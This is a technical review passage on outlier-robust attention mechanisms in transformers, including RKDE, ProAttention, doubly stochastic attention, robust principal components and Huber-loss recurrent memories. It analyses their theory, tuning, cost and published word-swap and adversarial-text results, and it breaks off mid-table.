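The theorem does not cover the method as Han and colleagues ran it. The proof allows for at most one spoiled block per outlier, but their blocks overlap, so one outlier can spoil many. They had found that small separate blocks showed the model too little of the sequence, so they used overlapping blocks, each 80% as long as the sequence. If no token repeats within a block, the block avoids one given outlier 20% of the time and five given outliers about 0.03% of the time. They describe the sampling as "with replacement". If that also allows repeats within a block, the figures rise to about 45% and 2%.

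When each block contains 80% of the tokens, the median block can be more likely to include a corrupted token than a block picked at random. This can happen when the token's key matches the query so well that every block containing it has a higher density than every block without it. With five blocks, the median block then leaves the token out only if at least three blocks do, which happens about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a block picked at random.

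The theorem describes the version with small separate blocks, which would reliably exclude such a token but would also exclude an informative one. If a name is the only good match for the query, its block has the highest density, and with three or more blocks the median never selects that block. The version with large blocks usually keeps a lone relevant token.

The theorem also applies to the estimated density of the keys, not the layer's output, and it covers a kernel built from sine functions instead of the Gaussian one. A block can have an ordinary density and still contain an extreme value that distorts the output. If all six tokens in the example have the same key, the three pairs have equal densities and the median may fall on any of them. Choosing the third pair gives an output of 5.5, or about 500,000 if the value 10 is replaced by a million. With enough separate blocks, the method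 bounds the outliers' effect on the density estimate, but it never bounds the effect of a value inside the chosen block.

Trimming also leaves tokens out, but chooses them by distance. Ordinary k-means clustering alternates between assigning points to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The trimmed version drops the most distant points before averaging. *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* (2025) constructs attention layers that perform both. An extremely sharp softmax is enough for the ordinary version, but it cannot filter out points before the centres move. The construction for the trimmed version scores points by Euclidean distance and replaces softmax with a function called norm-max.

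A trimmed point has no influence, but an outlier that isn't trimmed counts in full, so the protection fails once there are more outliers than points to be dropped. The construction proves that attention can perform trimming, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such layers.

### Capping the attention a token receives

A more direct approach is to limit the attention weights. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists clipping and quantising attention weights as ways to limit outliers, along with a training penalty for concentrating the weights on a few tokens. According to the review, none of these methods has a rigorous guarantee of better stability.

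In the earlier case where ProAttention made matters worse, the value 10 had an attention weight of 0.6, and four other values averaging 1 had weights of 0.1 each. Clipping the weights at 0.3 and rescaling them to add up to one reduces the output from 6.4 to 4.9. The outlier's final weight is 0.43, above the 0.3 cap, because rescaling raises every weight. Clipping doesn't change the values themselves, so the output still grows in proportion to the outlier's value.

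*Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) limits the total attention a token receives from all queries, whereas clipping limits what it receives from each one. Softmax makes the weights from each query add up to one, but the weights a token receives can add up to anything between zero and the number of queries. *Sinkformers* uses doubly stochastic attention, which requires the weights each token receives to add up to one as well.

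Sinkhorn's algorithm produces such a table by alternating two steps, as Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, set out:

1. Divide each row by its total.
2. Divide each column by its total, and return to step 1.

The starting table contains the exponentials of the attention scores. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues cap the number of iterations to limit computation, so the row and column totals may not all be exactly one.

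This is iterative reweighting, but it doesn't test whether a token is an outlier, because a column's scaling factor depends on how much attention the token attracts, not on how far its key or value lies from the others. The next table shows the effect for five queries and five tokens, whose values are 1, 1.2, 0.8, 1 and 10. A query that favours the 10 gives it six times the unnormalised weight of any other token, and a query that ignores it gives it one twenty-fifth of that of any other token. All other scores are equal.

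| Queries' scores for the value 10 | Softmax weight | Softmax output | Doubly stochastic weight | Doubly stochastic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five favour it | 60% | 6.40 | 20% | 2.80 |
| One favours it, four are neutral (figures for the one) | 60% | 6.40 | 48% | 5.28 |
| All five ignore it | 1% | 1.09 | 20% | 2.80 |

Column scaling completely cancels a token's advantage when every query favours it, so adding the same amount to the token's scores for all queries makes no difference. If only one query favours the token, most of the advantage remains, because the cap applies to the column's total and that query can take up nearly half of it.

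The last row shows the drawback. Each column must total exactly one, so every token must receive the same total attention. Softmax had almost removed the outlier, but Sinkhorn's algorithm restores it to an equal share. A relevant name that every query needs loses its extra weight.

*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) describes the general effect of doubly stochastic attention as more uniform attention, similar to raising the entropy of the weights. This can help against noise. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues cite an analysis in which doubly stochastic normalisation of a Gaussian kernel handles noise of uneven strength better than normalising rows alone. A likely reason is that independent noise in many dimensions adds about the same amount to a key's squared distance from every query. This multiplies every entry in the token's column by about the same factor.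 Column scaling removes that factor and restores the noisy token's weight, whereas RKDE attention would reduce the weight further. Which is better depends on whether the token still carries usable information.

Sander and colleagues support the constraint by observing that softmax attention matrices move closer to being doubly stochastic during training. This cannot be true of heads with an attention sink, because the sink's column total is far above one. Doubly stochastic attention rules out such sinks, so a head that relies on one to switch off would need another way to do so.

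The constraint also conflicts with the causal mask in a language model that predicts the next word. The first query can attend only to the first token, so it gives that token all its weight. The first token can then receive no more weight, so the second query must give all its weight to the second token, and so on. Every token ends up attending only to itself, so such a model would need a weaker version of the constraint.

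### Separating errors from the keys

Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, try to repair the keys instead of discounting tokens. Their attention with robust principal components stacks the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ and splits it in two, $K = L + S$. The matrix $L$ has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The matrix $S$ holds the errors, which may be very large but should affect only a few entries. The split solves

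$$\min_{L,S}\ \lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda\lVert S\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=K.$$

Here $\lVert L\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which is a convex stand-in for its rank, and $\lVert S\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $S$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of calling something an error. Each round of the algorithm has three steps, with a matrix $Y$ that records what $L$ and $S$ have so far failed to explain and a constant $\mu$ that sets the step size:

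1. Compute $K - L + Y/\mu$ and move every entry towards zero by $\lambda/\mu$, stopping at zero. The result is the new $S$.
2. Remove $S$ from the keys, adjust for $Y$, and approximate the remainder by a low-rank matrix, the new $L$.
3. Add $\mu(K-L-S)$ to $Y$.

The standard algorithm does step 2 by shrinking singular values. Teo and Nguyen replace this with a softmax attention step, because earlier work had found that attention outputs tend towards low rank. The layer outputs $L$ after a few rounds. To save computation, their main image models run four to six rounds in the first layer only, or two rounds in every layer.

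In the first round, $L$ and $Y$ are zero, so removing $S$ clips every key entry at $\lambda/\mu$. Teo and Nguyen set $1/\mu$ to four times the average absolute entry. With $\lambda = 4$, a value they use, the limit is sixteen times the average. This is very high at first, but becomes easier to exceed in later rounds as unexplained differences build up in $Y$.

Unlike the threshold in ProAttention, the limit adapts to the scale of the keys. But the average absolute value of the entries is sensitive to outliers. If more than one entry in sixteen has the same very large magnitude, the average rises so far that the first round clips none of them.

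Less of the original theory applies to the method than its derivation suggests. The theorem that the split recovers the true $L$ assumes errors at random positions throughout the matrix, but replacing a word changes its whole row, possibly without making any single entry unusually large. The theorem also applies to the exact solution, which a softmax step doesn't compute. Separately, the published step 2 has a sign error. It subtracts $Y/\mu$, but $L$ and $S$ enter the constraint in the same way, so both updates should add it.

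Teo and Nguyen designed the algorithm for symmetric attention, in which the queries equal the keys. In ordinary attention they clean only the keys, and they report that the method is less effective there because it handles only one corrupted matrix. The method can therefore limit a gross error in a key entry, but it is not applied to separate value vectors and does not bound them.

The motivation for the method is also disputed. Teo and Nguyen argue that attention performs kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a feature space, and that trained value vectors converge to those it predicts. Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, compared trained and predicted values in ten vision transformers. Even with columns matched as well as possible, the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.32. Teo and Nguyen also cited a falling projection error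 during training as evidence, but Sarıtaş and Yıldız traced the fall mainly to shrinking attention outputs. They do not dispute that the algorithm can work, and they suggest that softmax may be a good low-rank approximator for it. This seems right, since separating out large errors doesn't require attention to perform principal component analysis.

### Reweighting directions instead of tokens

Elliptical Attention leaves every token in place and changes how much each coordinate counts. Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Elliptical Attention*, start from the regression view behind RKDE attention, in which the layer estimates an unknown function from keys to values. If that function hardly changes along some coordinate, a difference in that coordinate should not make a key irrelevant. The layer therefore multiplies each coordinate by a relevance weight $m_i$ and uses the attention weights

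$$a_j \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top M k_j}{\sqrt D}\right), \qquad M = \mathrm{diag}(m_1,\dots,m_D).$$

The coordinate weights $m_i$ are scaled so that the largest is 1, and setting all of them to 1 gives ordinary attention. When the weights differ, the region of keys close to a query is an ellipsoid, stretched along the coordinates with the smallest weights.

Nielsen and colleagues call the distance in Elliptical Attention a Mahalanobis distance, but it discounts directions in which the estimated function varies little. The usual Mahalanobis distance, as *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) defines it, uses the inverse covariance matrix of the features, so it discounts directions in which the features themselves vary widely.

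The protection depends on which coordinate is corrupted. Suppose that $D = 64$, a query has the value 2 in some coordinate, and an attacker adds 16 to the same coordinate of a key. In ordinary attention, this raises the score by $2\times16/8 = 4$ and multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by 55. If $m_i$ is 0.1 for that coordinate, the score rises by 0.4 and the weight is multiplied by only 1.5. If $m_i$ is 1, there is no protection. All tokens share the same $M$, so the method can't down-weight a particular token for differing from the others.

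Nielsen and colleagues prove a bound on how far noise $\epsilon$ in the query can move the output:

$$\lVert \hat f(q) - \hat f(q+\epsilon)\rVert \le \Big(\sum_j \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_j^2M^2)}\,\lVert v_j\rVert\Big)\lVert\epsilon\rVert,$$

where each $K_j$ is a diagonal matrix that depends only on the keys. Smaller relevance weights make the bound tighter. But the bound grows with the length of the values, and it holds the keys and values fixed while the query changes. A corrupted token usually changes all three.

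Part of the improvement in the bound comes from flatter attention. Halving every $m_i$ would halve the bound, but its only effect would be to halve all the scores and make the attention weights more uniform. A smaller bound on the error also doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller.

The relevance weights are also sensitive to outliers. Nielsen and colleagues estimate $m_i$ as the average absolute change in coordinate $i$ of the values from one layer to the next, and they acknowledge that this estimate is prone to noise. Suppose all 256 tokens change by 1 in every coordinate, except that one token changes by 2,560 in a single coordinate. The average for that coordinate rises to 11, and after scaling, every other coordinate has a relevance weight of 0.09, so attention depends mostly on the corrupted coordinate. Using the median over tokens would prevent this but take some extra computation.

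### Robust losses in recurrent memories

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent models instead compress the past into a memory of fixed size and update it with each new token. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats this memory $\mathcal M$ as a regression from keys to their matching values. After each token, the model takes a gradient step to reduce the error $e_t = \lVert \mathcal M(k_t) - v_t\rVert$.

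Most earlier designs in their comparison use a squared error or a plain dot product as the objective. With squared error, a token that the memory predicts badly changes it the most. Behrouz and colleagues use Huber's loss in a model called Yaad, whose update is

$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1} - \eta_t\,g_t, \qquad g_t = \begin{cases} \nabla \ell_2 & \text{if } e_t \le \delta_t\\ \delta_t\,\nabla \ell_1 & \text{if } e_t > \delta_t.\end{cases}$$

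Here $W_t$ holds the memory's parameters, $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the squared error $\ell_2$ or the absolute error $\ell_1$, evaluated at the old parameters. Once the error exceeds the threshold $\delta_t$, the update no longer grows in proportion to it.

The simplest case is a memory that stores one number, with a key of 1 and no forgetting. Suppose it holds 1, the step size is 0.2 and the next value is 10. Under half the squared error, the memory moves to $1 + 0.2\times9 = 2.8$. Under Huber's loss with $\delta = 1$, it moves only to 1.2. If the next value is a million instead, the memory moves to 200,000.8 under half the squared error, but still only to 1.2 under Huber's loss. This bound on one token's influence holds after a single update, unlike the bound in ProAttention, because the new value is compared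 with the memory from before the token arrived.

The bound limits the error in the value but not the length of the key. In a memory that is a single matrix, the gradient is the error multiplied by the key, so doubling the key's length doubles the update even when the error stays at its cap. Yaad's memory is a two-layer network, where the gradient also depends on the network's current parameters. Normalising the keys would remove the most obvious way around the cap.

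Repeated outliers also weaken the protection, because Huber's loss limits each update but never reduces it to zero. In the one-number memory, it takes forty successive inputs of 10 to move the estimate from 1 to 9, compared with ten under squared error. A burst of identical corrupted tokens therefore takes longer to overwrite the memory, but the memory also adapts more slowly to a real change of subject.

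A recurrent model also has to set each token's influence when the token arrives. Unlike IRLS, Yaad can't reweight a token in a later round, because it doesn't store the original. The loss may limit the update from a surprising token that is needed later, such as a name that appears once and is the answer to a much later question.

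## Fitting the estimator: starting point, iterations, thresholds and cost

Anyone who implements robust attention has to decide where the reweighting starts, how many rounds to run, which threshold to use, and whether to train the network with the robust layer or add it after training.

### Where the rounds start

RKDE attention starts from equal density weights, so its first density estimate is the ordinary kernel density estimate. Han and colleagues also describe the starting weights as random, but they specify uniform weights for the experiments. In a language model, the equal weights cover only the tokens that the mask leaves visible. Because the layer normally runs only one iteration, the starting weights strongly affect the result, and random ones would make the output partly random.

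With more rounds, how much the starting point matters depends on the loss. Suppose all the density weight in the five-key example starts on the outlier. Under Huber's loss, the outlier's weight falls from 100% to 47% after one round and to 18% after two, and the weights then converge to the usual solution, in line with Kim and Scott's convergence theorem. Under Hampel's loss with thresholds 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the other four keys are 1.41 away from the estimate, beyond the last threshold, so they get zero weight and the outlier keeps all the weight however many rounds are run.

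ProAttention starts from the ordinary attention output, which an outlier token can shift so far that a redescending loss rejects every token. Racioppo's Polar Filter, the estimator behind the Polar Transformer, handles that case more gradually. It starts from the query, sums the robust weights to get $W$, and moves the token's state only a fraction $W/(c+W)$ of the way to the new estimate, where $c$ is a constant. If every token is far from the starting point, $W$ is close to zero and the state barely moves.

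### How many rounds

Han and colleagues chose one iteration for RKDE attention after trying up to five on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With Huber's loss, using five iterations instead of one raises clean accuracy from 72.83% to 72.98%, or about 75 more correctly classified images out of the 50,000 in the test set. Accuracy under PGD, an attack that repeatedly adjusts pixels to increase the model's error, rises from 44.15% to 44.18%. With Hampel's loss, both accuracies rise by 0.08 percentage points.

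ProAttention gains much more from extra rounds. Hou and colleagues used it, with MCP and $\gamma = 4$, in a BERT model that sorts AG News articles into four topics.

| Rounds | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 94.2% | 19.7% | 6.14 ms |
| 1 | 93.9% | 26.8% | 9.04 ms |
| 2 | 93.7% | 33.9% | 11.67 ms |
| 3 | 93.2% | 37.8% | 14.34 ms |
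| 4 | 93.7% | 37.2% | 17.33 ms |
| 5 | 93.6% | 39.2% | 19.89 ms |

The paper's main result for this attack, 39.2%, matches the five-round figure, although its default is three rounds. The full improvement therefore requires more than three times the running time of ordinary BERT.

Extra rounds help MCP because each one moves the estimate away from the outlier, which makes the outlier easier to detect in the next. With the same good values as before (1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1), a corrupted value of 5.5 with an attention weight of 0.45 gives an ordinary output of 3.03. With $\gamma = 4$, four rounds of MCP lower the estimate to 2.54, 1.69, 1.07 and 1.02. The corrupted token starts well inside the threshold and has 34% of the weight in the first round, 15% in the second and 0.8% in the third. In the fourth round it lies beyond the threshold and gets no weight.

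RKDE attention has less to gain, because its distances level off. In the five-key example, Huber's loss had nearly all its effect in the first round. This doesn't explain the result for Hampel's loss, which needed a second round to remove that outlier completely. Perhaps the keys in the trained models are so isolated that their density weights hardly differ in any round. The networks may also have adapted to the one-round output, since Han and colleagues train them with the robust layer in place.

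ProAttention with Huber's loss also gains little from extra rounds. With $\delta = 0.9$, accuracy under TextFooler is 24.2% at three rounds and 25.8% at eight. The distances that Hou and colleagues measured in BERT suggest that this is because Huber's loss discounts altered tokens only mildly, and a better centre would not make the discount much stronger. In the eleventh layer, it cuts the average altered token's weight by about a fifth, compared with about two fifths for MCP.

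Hou and colleagues also ran the algorithm on simulated data, where the loss came close to its final value in two or three rounds. On IMDB film reviews, however, accuracy under TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word substitutions, rose from 29.8% at three rounds to 44.6% at five. A flat loss curve on simulated data is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds to run.

### Thresholds for density weights

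Han and colleagues varied the Huber threshold $a$ on images and text. The text columns give perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia articles, with and without the "AAA" word swap.

| Threshold $a$ | Images: clean accuracy | Images: under PGD | Text: clean perplexity | Text: with swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 72.23% | 41.84% | 34.29 | 74.56 |
| 0.1 | 71.45% | 46.37% | 32.92 | 55.82 |
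| 0.2 | 72.83% | 44.15% | 32.87 | 55.97 |
| 0.4 | 71.62% | 43.87% | 32.29 | 55.68 |
| 1 | 70.34% | 41.96% | 32.48 | 57.37 |

Huber's loss should have very little effect with the threshold at $a = 1$. When the density weights start out equal, the average squared distance in feature space is always below 1, so a typical key keeps its full weight. No distance exceeds $\sqrt2$, so even the most isolated key has its weight multiplied by at least 0.71. On images, the benefit under PGD disappears at this threshold, which is consistent with the reweighting having produced that benefit.

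On text, however, the model with $a = 1$ keeps 91% of the improvement on swapped words, so most of that improvement seems to come from something other than discounting isolated keys. For example, RKDE attention also normalises the keys, which could help by itself. Testing a model with normalised keys and equal density weights would measure this effect, but the paper does not include that comparison.

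The limit on distances also lets us estimate how noisy these experiments are. For Hampel's loss, Han and colleagues set $b = 2a$ and $c = 3a$. At $a = 1$, $b$ is larger than any possible distance, so Hampel's loss gives every key the same weight as Huber's. The two rows of results should therefore differ only by chance. The perplexity on swapped words is 57.37 in one and 58.43 in the other. Under SPSA, an image attack that uses only the model's output scores, the accuracies are 48.22% and 50.23%. Differences of a point or two between settings may therefore be due to chance.

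Han and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 for images. It is the only value in the sweep at which clean accuracy exceeds the ordinary model's, by 0.6 points. At the neighbouring values of 0.1 and 0.4, clean accuracy is lower than the ordinary model's by a similar amount.

For SPKDE attention, the corresponding choice is the scaling factor $\beta$. Clean accuracy on ImageNet falls steadily from 74.25% at $\beta = 1.05$ to 72.64% at $\beta = 2$. Accuracy under PGD rises from 42.31% to a peak of 44.51% at 1.4, the value Han and colleagues use, then falls to 43.71% at 2, so their description of a larger $\beta$ as more robust holds only up to the peak. Under Vandermeulen and Scott's rule $\beta = 1/(1-\varepsilon)$, 1.4 would correspond to 29% contamination. But PGD can alter every pixel, so an attacked image may contain no clean patches, and $\beta$ is just a setting to tune here.

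### Thresholds for value distances

For ProAttention, the best threshold depends on the model and the attack. On AG News, accuracy with Huber's loss is not very sensitive to $\delta$. Under TextFooler, it is between 23.0% and 24.2% for $\delta$ from 0.6 to 1, then falls gradually to 20.0% at $\delta = 5$. That is close to ordinary BERT's 19.7%, as expected, because a threshold above nearly all the distances leaves the average unchanged. With MCP and two rounds, accuracy peaks at 33.9% for $\gamma = 4$ and is 28.7% at $\gamma = 1$. Clean accuracy stays between 92.9% and 93.7%.

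The trade-off is much steeper for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Hou and colleagues used DistilBERT for this task, with thresholds about a tenth as large. The attack in this table is TextFooler with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between a word and its replacement.

| MCP threshold $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
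| Ordinary DistilBERT | 62.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.3 | 62.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.4 | 56.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 20.2% |
| 0.6 | 53.1% | 16.3% |

The task has two possible answers, so a clean accuracy of 53.1% is not far above guessing. In their summary for this task, Hou and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 63.3%, from $\gamma = 0.2$, and an accuracy under attack of 28.2%, from $\gamma = 0.4$. No single model in the sweep achieves both. A threshold of 0.3 looks like the best choice, because it more than doubles the accuracy under attack and barely lowers accuracy on clean text.

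At $\gamma = 0.2$, accuracy under attack is also close to the original model's. This fits the earlier suspicion that the code handles zero weights differently from the pseudocode, perhaps by returning the ordinary output when every token lies beyond the threshold.

Hou and colleagues tuned $\delta$ and $\gamma$ for the best results, and in their sweeps they measured performance under the same attacks that they report. In practice, a defender has to fix the threshold before knowing which attack will come. On IMDB with three rounds, the best $\gamma$ is 3 against the synonym attack PWWS, 4 against TextFooler and the misspelling attack DeepWordBug, and 5 against TextBugger. Choosing $\gamma$ separately for each attack raises the average accuracy under attack only slightly here, from 37.3% at a fixed $\gamma = 4$ to 38.2%. The gain is much larger on textual entailment, where the best threshold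 for one measure is poor for the other.

Tuning the threshold on the test set also overstates accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. Hou and colleagues' results for T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, are all multiples of 1/101, which suggests about 100 test sentences. An accuracy near 60% then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If five thresholds were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear nearly 6 points better than it is. The inflation is smaller when all thresholds are tested on the same sentences, since their errors are correlated. Choosing the threshold on separate data, and with a different attack, would remove the problem.

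### MCP for small models, Huber for large ones

Hou and colleagues recommend MCP for models of about 100 million parameters, such as BERT and the image classifier ViT, where it gives the most robustness and lowers clean accuracy only slightly. For the 7-billion-parameter models LLaMA and Vicuna, a chatbot derived from LLaMA, they recommend Huber's loss or Huber-MCP to avoid the drop in clean accuracy described earlier.

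T5 lies between the two groups in size and in results. Its clean accuracy on a sentiment task falls from 89.1% to 85.1% with three rounds of MCP and $\gamma = 3$, and is 95.0% with Huber's loss and $\delta = 3$. The test is small, so both differences from the original model could be partly due to chance.

The evidence that size is the cause is weak, because the models also differ in architecture, training and task, and the two largest belong to one family. Attention sinks could be part of the explanation. In the earlier example, where a sink takes 90% of the attention, MCP set the head's small output to 0. Huber-MCP with $\delta = 9$, a setting that Hou and colleagues used for LLaMA, leaves that output unchanged. MCP would harm a model that relies on many such small outputs. But MCP does little harm to BERT, which also has sinks, so they can't be the whole explanation. Tests on several sizes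 of one model family would separate the effect of size from the other differences.

### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

Adding a robust layer to a finished model relies on the training data having been clean enough for ordinary attention to learn from, and on the later layers still working with a changed average. Han and colleagues note that using robust attention only at inference is sufficient if the training data are clean, and would save considerable training time. But they use it in both training and inference because the data in either stage may be contaminated.

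They found that robust attention lowered the training loss on standard datasets, and they suggest that those datasets may contain noise or outliers. The lower loss is weak evidence of this, because RKDE attention also changes what the network can compute. For instance, its output can fall outside the range of the values, and that extra freedom could lower the loss even on clean data.

Racioppo's Robust Filter Attention relies most on training to set its parameters. Every attention head learns its own noise levels and the parameter that sets how quickly a token's influence falls with distance. This adds about 0.02% to the parameter count. Nobody has to pick a threshold by hand, but training on ordinary text encourages robustness only to the irregularities in that text. If an attack produces a different kind of outlier, the learned settings may not down-weight it enough.

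Training also requires gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each value. A program can compute them by working backwards through every round. For Huber's loss in one dimension, once the rounds have converged, differentiating the condition that the pulls balance gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial v_j} = \frac{a_j\,\rho''(r_j)}{\sum_m a_m\,\rho''(r_m)}.$$

The second derivative $\rho''$ is 1 within the threshold and 0 beyond it. In the five-value example with $\delta = 1$, the gradient is therefore 0.25 for each of the four close values and 0 for the outlier. Treating the robust weights as constants is a common shortcut that needs less memory but gives the outlier a gradient of 0.028. Differentiating only the last round, including the weights, gives 0.243 for each close value and 0 for the outlier. These gradients are nearly exact because each round shrinks the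 influence of the starting point by a factor of 36.

MCP creates a harder problem for training. A token beyond the threshold has zero weight, so small changes to its value or attention weight leave the output unchanged. That query then provides no gradient through the token, even if rejecting it caused the error. For tokens close to the estimate, the weight $1/r$ changes extremely fast and can produce very large gradients unless the program caps it.

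Fine-tuning with ProAttention in place works in practice. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on examples produced by TextFooler, with and without the MCP layer. Over five epochs, accuracy under that attack rose from 37.8% to 53.0% with the layer and from 19.7% to 40.1% without it. Clean accuracy with the layer also rose, from 93.2% to 93.9%, which suggests that the later layers partly adjusted to the changed averages.

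### Run time and memory

On ImageNet, Han and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per iteration for DeiT, a standard image transformer, and 0.37 for median-of-means attention. RKDE attention took 0.43 seconds with one round and 0.84 with five. SPKDE attention took 1.45 seconds, about four times as long as DeiT, because of its quadratic program, so they left it out of their tests on larger models.

For BERT, three rounds of ProAttention increase the running time by a factor of 2.3, and each further round adds between 2 and 3 milliseconds. To compare methods independently of hardware, Hou and colleagues count multiplications for $N$ tokens, vectors of length $D$ and $K$ rounds:

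- Ordinary attention needs $2N^2D$, half for the scores and half for the average.
- ProAttention needs $(1+2K)N^2D$ by their count, which appears to omit the average that provides the starting point. With it, the total is $(2+2K)N^2D$, or four times the ordinary cost at three rounds.
- RKDE attention needs $(2+3K)N^2D + 2KN^3$.

The cubic term would make RKDE attention impractical for long texts. With one round and $D = 128$, it takes 4.5 times as much computation as ordinary attention at 256 tokens and 34.5 times as much at 4,096. The term arises because each position in a masked language model has its own set of density weights. A single round can avoid it because the starting weights are all equal, so a running sum over the tokens gives each position's density estimate. A second round starts from unequal weights, so the running sum no longer works.

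Racioppo's layer avoids this overhead by testing keys only against the query. It reuses the query–key products that ordinary attention already computes, so the largest part of the computation stays the same.

Memory also limits ProAttention, because its published code builds a table of distances between every output and every value. At 32,768 tokens, this table takes 2.1 gigabytes per attention head at two bytes per entry, or about 69 gigabytes for 32 heads. Training needs more, because the code keeps the tables from each iteration to compute gradients.

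Ordinary attention no longer needs tables of this kind, because fused kernels such as FlashAttention process the keys and values in blocks and keep only running totals. ProAttention's code takes the finished table of attention weights as its input, so it cannot use such a kernel unchanged. But both sums in a round, $\sum_j a_jw_jv_j$ and $\sum_j a_jw_j$, can be accumulated block by block. A fused version would recompute the attention scores in every round, which would raise the computation for three rounds from 4 to 5.5 times that of ordinary attention. Its memory use would grow only in proportion to the length of the text.

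When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache and computes only the newest token's output. ProAttention works with this cache because it can reweight the stored values for the new query without changing them. With an efficient kernel, each round reads the values once more, so three rounds read 2.5 times as much data from the cache as ordinary attention.

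RKDE attention is harder to update as tokens arrive, because each new key changes the estimated density at all the old ones. With one round, the program can store a running density total for every cached token and add one kernel value to each total when a new token arrives. With more rounds, it would have to recompute the density weights from all pairs of tokens for each new token.

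## Results on corrupted text

Researchers have tested robust attention on text in two main ways. In the first, they replace some words of an article with nonsense and measure how well a language model predicts the words that follow. In the second, a program misspells words or swaps them for synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong answer. In published results, robust attention improves scores on both tests, but a 2026 rerun of the first casts doubt on much of that improvement.

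### Swapping words for "AAA"

The usual score for next-word prediction is perplexity. If a model gives probability $p_t$ to the word that actually comes at position $t$, then over $T$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

The average in the brackets is the loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. Adding a fixed amount to the loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor, so it is easier to compare the damage from attacks by the rise in loss than by the difference in perplexity.

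Han and colleagues trained their models on WikiText-103, which holds about 103 million words from 28,000 Wikipedia articles, and tested them on 60 other articles. For the word-swap test, they replaced selected keywords in the test articles with the token "AAA" without retraining the models, and left stop words such as "the" unchanged. The table gives test perplexity for two model sizes. FourierFormer is an earlier design that replaces the Gaussian kernel with one built from sine functions.

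| Attention | Small: clean | Small: swapped | Medium: clean | Medium: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.29 | 74.56 | 29.60 | 68.12 |
| RKDE, Huber | 32.29 | 55.68 | 27.89 | 51.22 |
| RKDE, Hampel | 32.35 | 57.92 | 27.44 | 51.03 |
| SPKDE | 32.18 | 54.97 | 27.35 | 49.14 |
| Median-of-means | 34.68 | 52.14 | 29.98 | 47.92 |
| FourierFormer | 32.85 | 68.33 | 28.01 | 65.27 |
| FourierFormer with median-of-means | 33.14 | 50.96 | 29.02 | 44.97 |

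RKDE and SPKDE attention outperform the ordinary model even on clean text. Median-of-means attention does slightly worse there, which Han and colleagues attribute to its using only part of the sequence, but it does best on text with swapped words.

Most of the damage remains even with robust attention. The swaps raise the loss by 0.78 in the small ordinary model, by 0.54 with RKDE attention and Huber's loss, and by 0.41 with median-of-means attention. The two robust methods therefore leave 70% and 53% of the damage. Some of it is unavoidable, because discounting "AAA" does not bring back the keyword it replaced.

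Another part may come from the scoring. If the words to be predicted also come from the altered article, the model has to predict "AAA". Suppose it gives "AAA" a probability of one in 100,000, and "AAA" makes up 2.5% of the words. Those words alone raise the average loss by about 0.2, and discounting the swapped words in the context would not reduce that.

The test is also an easy one in an important respect. Every corrupted word is the same string, so a search for "AAA" would find them all, which is not true of misspellings or synonyms. (The repetition may still make the test harder for methods based on key density.)

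The paper's figures for the unprotected models are also inconsistent. A perplexity of 74.56 corresponds to a loss of 4.31, but the paper's table lists 4.53, which would mean a perplexity of 93. Averaging over passages or runs can't explain the gap, because an average of perplexities is never lower than the perplexity computed from the average loss. The other unprotected models show similar gaps under the word swap, while the robust models' losses and perplexities nearly agree.

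### Copied baselines and a rerun

Later papers adopted the word-swap test, and it matters whether they reran the ordinary transformer. Nielsen and colleagues report 32.00 on clean text and 52.59 on swapped text for Elliptical Attention, at a stated swap rate of 2.5%. Their figures for the ordinary transformer, SPKDE and median-of-means attention match Han and colleagues' to two decimal places, so Nielsen and colleagues appear to have copied those figures.

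Nielsen and colleagues also tried their method with random coordinate weights instead of estimated ones. Its perplexity on swapped text was 46.82, better than Elliptical Attention and every other method they compared, though its perplexity on clean text rose to 37.84. They suggest that randomness during training makes a model more robust. Flatter attention could also contribute, because weights drawn between 0 and 1 shrink the attention scores. A model can therefore do well on this test without estimating which tokens or directions are unreliable.

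Teo and Nguyen trained their own baseline, a language model with symmetric attention. Adding robust principal components to its first four layers lowered perplexity by about one point on both clean text (from 36.36 to 35.26) and swapped text (from 44.32 to 43.16). The swaps raise perplexity by 22% with or without the robust layers, so the method improves the language model without making it more resistant to the swaps.

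The most informative rerun is in *QUEST*, by Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026). They trained ordinary transformers and models with QUEST attention, which normalises the keys, and tested both at three stated swap rates.

| Model | Clean | 1.5% swapped | 2.5% swapped | 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
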